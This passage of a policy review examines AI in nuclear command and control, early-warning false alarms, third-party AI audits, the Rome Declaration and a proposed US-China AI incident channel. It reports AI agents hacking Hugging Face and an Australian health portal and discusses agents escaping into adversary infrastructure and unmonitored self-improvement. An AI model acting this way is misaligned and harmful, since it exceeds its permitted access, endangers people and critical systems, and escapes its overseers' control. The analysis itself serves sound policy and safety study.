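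These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA, but they do not rule out inspections. Inspectors could visit large data centers, and a rough threshold that needs regular revision may still be better than none. FAS also goes too far when it writes in its summary that no international mechanisms for governing AI exist, since it cites a Council of Europe convention on AI two pages later.

### Eight uses and five options

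Participants identified eight ways AI could enter the nuclear enterprise but did not rate them all. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, assessed many of the same functions in a second essay for the meeting.

| Use | What AI might do | Assessed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate nuclear explosions, aging and safety | Lower (participants) |
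| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data, including warning of launches | Could raise or lower risk (participants); false alarms a modest risk (Long) |
| Decision-making | Support military conferences, advise the president | Potentially extreme (participants) |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targeting | On the lower side (Long) |
| Communications | Route messages, restore broken links | On the lower side (Long) |
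| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict failures | Modest or negligible (Long) |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments | Modest or negligible (Long) |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier communications to automated launch | From low to extreme, depending on the role |

Long shows how easily a tool can move from a safe use to a dangerous one. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Someone could put it on a tablet, add links to databases, have the software predict what the president wants to know, and finally have it recommend a course of action. Each step sounds reasonable, and each probably adds some risk. Long also explains why a government might go as far as automating launch procedures. Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers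 with launch authority, so they built a semi-automated system, Perimetr, that could enable a launch without further orders from them. A leader with similar fears today might want an AI version.

AI outside NC3 could also make nuclear war more likely. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles or submarines, the second country might feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them.

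After the meeting FAS drew up five policy options, and noted that no participant had necessarily endorsed them:

- Set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, with no authority to launch and narrow roles for decision-support tools.
- Create a special testing regime for nuclear uses, since ordinary software checks will not be strict enough.
- Start with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, and stop tools from drifting into more sensitive ones.
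- Set up regular channels between government, AI developers, national laboratories and the military, including a way to report incidents.
- Build international norms in small steps instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution.

### How an error could travel through early warning

Early warning is a good test of these ideas, because AI could plausibly help there and a mistake could be catastrophic. The United States watches for missile launches with infrared sensors and radar, and computers already process much of the data. The military uses older, rule-based AI to merge data from several command centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' report on the first roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

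Long writes that newer AI could compare what the sensors detect with records of past launches and quickly add other intelligence, such as whether an adversary has raised its nuclear readiness or changed its submarine patrols. If this worked, officers would get a better assessment sooner, and the president would have more time to decide.

But a machine-learning model learns from examples and may fail when conditions differ from them. The records contain many test launches but no nuclear missile attack, so the model would have no real examples of the event that is most important to detect. An adversary could also tamper with its training data or feed it misleading signals. Either problem might lead the model to report an attack that was not happening, and analysts might be unable to trace how it reached that conclusion.

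The way the system presents its finding could then make the error worse. Jon Wolfsthal, who directed FAS's global risk program at the time, gives the example of a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red box that reads "missile launch preparation detected". A designer could choose either for much the same observation, but they would leave very different impressions.

The officer at the screen may also trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, argued in an essay for the first roundtable that people rarely overrule a machine this way. He added that there would probably be no time for an independent check, so a human in the loop may not be enough, as the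 Bulletin's board also warned in 2026.

Even an accurate system could leave leaders less time to decide. Participants in 2025 worried that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and so speed up a conflict. A panelist in 2026 said delay can be useful in a crisis because it gives diplomats a chance to talk. FAS adopted this concern in *Converging Risks*, which treats shorter decision time as the most significant way AI affects stability between nuclear powers.

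FAS's publications differ on the stakes of using AI in early warning. Its 2025 report lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the present system. A memo by an FAS policy fellow, however, puts early warning in the high-stakes group, along with decision support.

The 2025 participants were mainly thinking of rule-based software and worried more once generative AI came up, which explains part of the disagreement. But "low-stakes" is the wrong term for a warning of nuclear attack. The participants concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have little chance to check the result, and early warning can easily meet all of these conditions. Long is right to compare AI with the existing system rather than a perfect one, but his comparison is about how likely a false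 alarm is, and it also matters whether people believe it. If officers have learned to doubt a system that often gives false alarms, replacing it with one that rarely does but that everyone trusts could increase the danger.

### Tests and limits

In 2025 FAS reported that the United States had no agreed guidance for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It recommended writing that guidance, keeping AI away from launch authority, training people to work with AI under stress, and talking to other nuclear powers. Its best recommendation was probably to compare AI with the alternatives first. If the goal is to give a president more time, a change in nuclear doctrine might achieve it with less risk. FAS also noted that much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI, so the government still has a chance to set rules before installing it.

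The 2026 options are more concrete. Testers would look for false alarms, manipulation by an adversary and declining accuracy, and would assess the operators and the AI together in realistic conditions. Designers would avoid systems that automatically shorten deliberation. An agency would need a new review, new tests and new permission to move a tool from a support role to a more sensitive one.

The fellow's memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, proposes the most detailed tests. Evaluators would measure how often a model hallucinates, using data like what it would process in service, some of it secret. They would also observe how operators handle the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on it. Five defense and nuclear bodies would write the framework, and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply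 it with Strategic Command. An obvious weakness is that Strategic Command would help judge whether it should use AI after already saying that it will.

In *On the Precipice*, Peter Hays (2026), a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, approaches the subject through the modernization of NC3. He assumes that the new system should include AI, as long as it makes NC3 more resilient and people keep meaningful control. He also worries that too many organizations share responsibility for the work. He quotes a 2025 promise by General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. This is broader than a 2024 law, which mentions human action only in executing such a decision. Cotton's promise should therefore cover early warning, though it does not specify what the human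 would be able to check.

Neither the two roundtable reports nor the fellow's memo sets a passing threshold, such as a maximum false-alarm rate. Without one, an agency could run every test on the list and still approve a system it had wanted from the start, whatever the results.

### An independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations

Outside the project, FAS has worked on the oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its most ambitious proposal is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They object that AI companies either test their own models or choose the firms that do, and argue that no one would accept this for cars, aircraft or drugs. They overstate the problem a little when they write that safety claims rest "entirely" on such tests. According to the fellow's memo, a federal agency,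 the National Nuclear Security Administration, already tests frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks.

Under their plan, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that AI companies could choose to join. It would accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards, assign them to member companies, and support them with fees from those companies. Assigning auditors this way would remove most of their incentive to be lenient in order to win a company's next contract. The plan is stricter than the system for financial audits, in which public companies choose their own auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government supervision to direct testing by an agency, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert.

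The weak point is that companies could decline to join, and those with the most to hide would have the best reason to do so. The clearinghouse might also be lenient with its members to keep their fees. It would probably work only if customers, insurers or the government refused to deal with companies that had not joined.

The proposal is one of many, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers others from legislators, the executive branch and industry. In December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. This gives Garcia and Siegel Singh the outside auditors they wanted, but the companies would apparently still do the hiring.

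### Fellows and state governments

In October 2026 FAS announced a new group of AI safety policy fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants. According to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, each fellow works part-time on one policy idea until the end of February 2027 and receives a $5,000 stipend. The fellows' subjects include biosecurity and the evaluation of frontier models for government use.

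In FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), Clara Langevin of its AI policy team explained the timing. She pointed to the summer's incidents, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face and another had broken into a data portal of Australia's public health system. In the 2025 report, Wolfsthal had called AI agents "rudimentary", though he warned that the danger might be closer than it looked.

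FAS also publishes proposals about ordinary government work. One recommends that states set up "AI Resilience Cohorts", groups of early-career technologists in key offices, with Virginia and New Jersey as early candidates. Many states have AI policies and task forces but lack people who can build and maintain the systems. This small proposal addresses the same shortage of expertise that FAS put first in *Converging Risks*. Junior staff could help an office use AI well, but they might find it hard to stop a bad purchase.

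### Whose views, and who paid

The recommendations in the project's reports are the closest thing to FAS positions on AI, because its staff wrote them and FAS published them under its own name. However, FAS still attributes the views in them to "the authors". The essays by Panda, Long and Aguirre give their own views, and Hays takes sole responsibility for his paper. The risk assessment framework is a fellow's proposal. The clearinghouse plan carries its authors' names, so it is safest to treat it as their proposal, which FAS published.

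FLI's funding raises a fair question because FLI is an advocate in this debate. Its 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On February 5, 2025, three weeks before the first roundtable, it published *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, which called for an international framework on AI in NC3. Aguirre then wrote one of the three background essays for that roundtable.

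FAS describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and states in the project's reports that the views in them do not necessarily reflect those of the funders or participants. This disclaimer covers only the views expressed, not whether FLI helped choose the topics or guests, or saw drafts before publication.

The reports give little sign that FLI dictated conclusions. FAS published Long's view that the risk of AI false alarms is modest, recommended some nuclear uses of AI, and reported participants' doubts about large international institutions. Hays, whose funding came from the Carnegie Corporation, also insisted on human control. FLI more likely influenced which questions FAS asked. One would expect an organization like FLI to fund an 18-month project on AI and catastrophe, and a different funder might have wanted more on fraud, jobs or wasted public money.

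## Pugwash and the Union of Concerned Scientists: treaties, dialogue and company regulation

FAS writes mainly for officials in Washington. Pugwash, with its tradition of track-two diplomacy, tries to reach several governments at once. Its main texts on AI in 2025 and 2026 came out of meetings, and only one of them, a statement by the Pugwash Council, sets out Pugwash's own position. UCS works mostly inside the United States. One of its scientists has argued that a channel for governments to communicate about AI incidents is useless unless those governments also regulate AI companies.

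### Chicago and Hiroshima, 2025

In July 2025, 80 years after the first nuclear test, Nobel laureates and nuclear specialists met for three days at the University of Chicago. Pugwash and the Bulletin hosted the meeting with two other organizations. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) credits the physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross with the idea. It lists Alexandra Bell and Daniel Holz of the Bulletin on the organizing committee, along with Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash. Nobody on the committee represented FAS or UCS.

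Thirteen laureates and 40 nuclear experts issued the final declaration (UChicago News, 2025). Pugwash counts nine recommendations in it, UChicago News 13 and the assembly's website 14, presumably because some paragraphs contain several requests. In the only paragraph about AI, the signers asked nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command and control, and to allow more time to check whether information is reliable.

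The signers also asked for a "two-person rule", requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their most concrete request, and the United States would have to change its procedures to meet it, because the president can order a nuclear strike alone. They justified the rule on the grounds that people make mistakes, but a second person might also question a computer's advice. The rule would help less if both people relied on the same misleading computer output.

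Laura Grego, a senior research director at UCS, called the declaration a necessary step but did not expect governments to change course just because laureates had spoken, according to Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks*.

Pugwash held its own conference in Hiroshima that November. In a statement published afterwards (Pugwash, 2025), its Council wrote that AI and other new technologies could make accidental war more likely by shortening the time for decisions and creating new vulnerabilities. The Council also wrote that AI raises new concerns about synthetic biology, and that the treaty banning biological weapons has no system for verifying that its members comply. It added that AI may help people discover highly toxic molecules.

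The Council's remedies were cautious. It wanted countries to reach "common understandings" of how AI applies to nuclear systems before anyone set specific standards or controls, and it said that new norms "and potentially treaties" would be needed. This order makes sense because governments can hardly regulate something they describe in different ways, but it also gives a reluctant government an excuse to discuss definitions for years. The Council did not discuss loss of control. Surprisingly, it also did not ask for human control over nuclear decisions, though it cited the Chicago declaration in a footnote.

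### A day of discussion in Rome

On July 13, 2026, Pugwash brought together 20 specialists in computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. They discussed the overall challenges of AI, its use in nuclear warning and command and in verifying arms control, and lessons from past arms control for governing AI. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) summarizes a range of views, and Pugwash warns against treating it as a consensus or a formal policy.

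The summary is best on human control. The Bulletin's board had warned six months earlier that a human in the loop may not be enough, but it did not specify what a leader would need. The workshop's participants said that decision-makers must understand the system, be able to challenge its output, have access to an independent assessment, and keep the authority and time to reject its advice.

The specialists also thought AI could support arms control by analyzing satellite images, helping to identify nuclear tests and supplementing inspections where access is limited. But a system good enough to verify a treaty might also expose a country's hidden missiles, so more information does not always make nuclear powers safer.

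Like participants in FAS's meetings, the group doubted that anyone could simply copy nuclear institutions for AI. It preferred several layers of rules, from legal bans to industry codes, covering weapons and particular uses rather than all AI development. Its practical suggestions included stronger authentication of orders, agreements not to attack command systems, and restrictions on silent software updates. The restrictions on updates may matter a great deal, because officers who have learned the faults of one version could find themselves relying on another in a crisis.

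### The Rome Declaration

A much larger meeting, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, opened the next day in the gardens of the papal summer residence at Castel Gandolfo. More than 200 people took part, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Schmidt thought the Vatican could bring together a more diverse group than anyone else could, and that the Pope could reach 2 billion people, compared with perhaps a million for Schmidt himself (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026).

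Several organizations share the credit for the meeting. In *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' group that won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, says it initiated the assembly with the Chicago group. Rome Reports' *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* names the Domus Communis Foundation, which Cardinal Silvano Tomasi chairs, as the main organizer. In *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, Pugwash calls itself "an organizing partner". Pugwash sent eight people, and Hallberg gave a keynote speech.

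Holz, who chairs the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, spoke when the assembly presented its declaration on July 16. Neither Clarke nor Pugwash mentions FAS or UCS, though people from either group could have attended. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that more than a dozen laureates signed the declaration that day. Religion Watch counts 30 laureates at the assembly, so some apparently did not sign at the ceremony. The participants adopted the text themselves, so it is not a formal position of Pugwash or the Bulletin.

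The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) has six principles, but its demands fall more naturally under three subjects.

| Subject | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Negotiations to eliminate them within a set period; an end to the arms race; lower alert levels; more time for decisions; better crisis communications |
| AI in nuclear operations | No automated system making the final launch decision; a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI; reviews of how AI could manipulate or take over nuclear forces |
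| AI development | Published principles for how models behave, with liability for developers; no fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it; a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI |

The demands on AI development go much further than the Pugwash workshop did three days earlier, when its participants favored rules for how AI is used. They also go further than the Bulletin's board, which asked nothing of AI companies in January. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same, perhaps faster than people can follow. The signers would allow it if a company could monitor and stop it, but they do not say who would judge that, and any company is likely to say that it can. On the slowdown, they mention verification and outside evaluations but do not say which models to slow or by how much.

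The idea of a slowdown soon had support inside the industry. On July 29, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Clarke calls their request vague.

No government appears to have adopted the declaration. In remarks published as *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger*, IPPNW co-founder James Muller (2026) told the assembly that American and Russian observers were present. The American came from the embassy to the Holy See, but the Russian was a scientist and IPPNW leader, not a diplomat. The UCS scientist Sara Al-Sayed (2026) recalls in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the Trump administration criticized AI developers in September for "doomerism" and for "globalist governance" proposals. The administration is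 therefore unlikely to support an international slowdown.

Muller thinks that nobody can keep AI out of nuclear systems and that the only solution is to abolish the weapons. If he is right, the treaty his own assembly proposed is pointless. But abolition is surely harder, since it would require nine governments to give up their arsenals, while most of them probably don't want a machine to decide on a launch anyway.

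In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin calls the Rome declaration a useful starting point but notes that the Chicago declaration was more specific about human control and decision time. He wants to start with smaller steps that governments could take without waiting for a treaty: telling each other their principles for human control, giving notice of exercises with autonomous systems and setting up procedures for AI incidents.

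### What would count as reckless?

The proposed treaty depends on the word "reckless", which the signers do not define. A system that could launch missiles without human approval would clearly violate it, and software that predicts when a generator will fail would not. Most of the uses governments want, such as combining sensor data for early warning or suggesting options to a president, fall between these two. Every government will describe its own work as careful, so the treaty would need a test that does not rely on that government's opinion.

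The declaration's phrase "meaningful human control" is the best place to look for one. Gryazin holds that leaders must at least know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A treaty could turn these requirements into duties. For example, a state would violate the treaty by passing AI-generated warnings to its leaders without labeling them, or by giving its leaders no independent source to compare them with.

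Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, would also require preparation. Probasco, who once operated Tomahawk missiles and the Aegis missile-defense system for the US military, told the assembly that a state unwilling to pay for training, certification, exercises and oversight "has already delegated the decision to the machine", whatever its written policy. The standard is demanding but fairly practical, because a government could show others its training rules without revealing its software.

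Verifying the software itself would be much harder. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but a program cannot be observed from outside, and its owner can change it soon after the inspectors leave. To examine it properly, inspectors would need access to one of a country's most secret systems, and anything they learned could help an enemy attack it. They would also need to know how officers behave under stress, which they could not learn from the code.

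The workshop's participants thought that such difficulties should not prevent early agreement on a few core norms, above all that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The ban on biological weapons offers mixed evidence for this view. Most countries seem to have obeyed it without a verification system, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret program. Leaders have less temptation to cheat on a norm about launch authority, because few want to give that authority away. However, the Soviet Perimetr system shows that a leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate may automate much of the launch process.

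A narrow ban on automated launch would therefore be worth having even if nobody could verify it. A ban on all "reckless integration" would probably be only a statement of good intentions until governments agreed on specific duties. Some of the declaration's nuclear demands might do more to keep humans in control. If a country stored its warheads away from its missiles, its leaders could not launch within minutes because of a false warning, whether from AI or an old radar. Inspectors could also verify that the warheads were stored separately.

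Nuclear powers have resisted such steps because they fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack, and the political climate has worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on other nuclear or AI issues.

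### A channel for AI incidents

Al-Sayed published her article on UCS's blog on November 18, 2026, the week President Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. She examined whether the United States and China could adapt the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

The centers, one in each capital, work around the clock and exchange short messages in set formats, mostly about arms control agreements. Before testing a long-range missile, for example, one side tells the other the planned date, the launch area and where the missile should land. The receiving center passes the notice to the people watching for an attack, so they know to expect a launch. The centers handle routine business, while leaders have a separate hotline for crises. Routine exchanges give both sides regular practice and make it easier to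 notice anything unusual.

Al-Sayed worries most that AI agents might break into an adversary's critical infrastructure, partly because of lax safety at the company that built them. Suppose an American company's agent disabled part of China's electricity grid. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or the start of a war. The danger would be greater if the agent reached military networks that also serve nuclear forces. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which was still current, suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons to respond to some non-nuclear attacks.

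A prompt notice could identify the agent, list the systems it had entered and explain what the company was doing to stop it. This would give Chinese officials a reason to wait, and they could check the details against their own computer logs. The notice would not prove innocence, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Al-Sayed thinks the set formats would also help by forcing both governments to think about technical and organizational questions in advance.

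She objects that the centers were designed for governments reporting on their own actions. When the United States announces a missile test, it already has all the facts because it planned the test. When an AI agent escapes, the company is likely to know first, and the government cannot warn other governments until it finds out. The US government only encourages companies to give it access to their models, and Al-Sayed finds little independent testing or monitoring. Some of the breaches of 2026 came to light months later, and some only because companies reported themselves.

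She also fears that a channel between states would draw attention away from the developers, making a company's safety failure look like a diplomatic problem. She concludes that the model is "pointless" without state regulation of AI companies and ways to hold them accountable.

"Pointless" is too strong. The country under attack could use the channel to ask a question, and the other government could then call the company. Intelligence agencies may also notice an incident by themselves. But Al-Sayed is right about the main weakness, and a fairly narrow law requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government within hours would fix much of it. Her wider concerns, such as industry spending and talk of an "AI race", are worth discussing, but the channel can work without settling them.

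Others share her doubts about voluntary rules. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the industry's new safety accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

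### What the American and Chinese leaders agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), even this was hard to achieve because China tends to distrust American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. The understanding was nonbinding, and Gryazin notes that it did not define how human control should work in practice.

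At their summit of September 23–25, 2026, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. When Al-Sayed wrote in November, they still had to work out a mechanism for it. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

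Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but being "involved" is a weaker requirement than being in control, and there is no text to hold anyone to. The Bulletin's board had asked in January for talks on military AI that included Russia, and the leaders had met only part of that request. There was no visible progress on Al-Sayed's main point. The governments had promised each other a channel but had not publicly agreed to make companies supply the information for it.

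Specialists disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to anything like an arms control deal. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss slowing frontier AI, a position closer to the Rome Declaration. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, based partly on existing talks about military safety at sea. Their proposal would fit well with Al-Sayed's, because officials could use the meetings to decide what counts as an incident and the channel to report one.

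### Data centers and company power

Al-Sayed begins from the "catastrophic risks" of powerful AI models, which is unusual for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). The UCS home page features a report on how California's data centers affect the state's electricity system and the people who pay for it. UCS files the report under energy and has no heading for AI. Its other main subjects are climate, transportation, food, nuclear weapons, and science and democracy. Under science and democracy, it highlights a tracker of the second Trump administration's attacks on science rather than the AI-generated disinformation that worries the Bulletin's board.

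The UCS home page, though only a rough guide to the organization's priorities, suggests that UCS treats AI mainly as a matter of energy and corporate power, with catastrophic risk a more recent concern of its security staff. Al-Sayed's article, which gives a staff scientist's view rather than a formal UCS position, combines these concerns. She fears an international catastrophe, and her first remedy is to regulate the companies at home. UCS has long worked on the safety of nuclear reactors, another technology whose operators know more about its faults than the public does.
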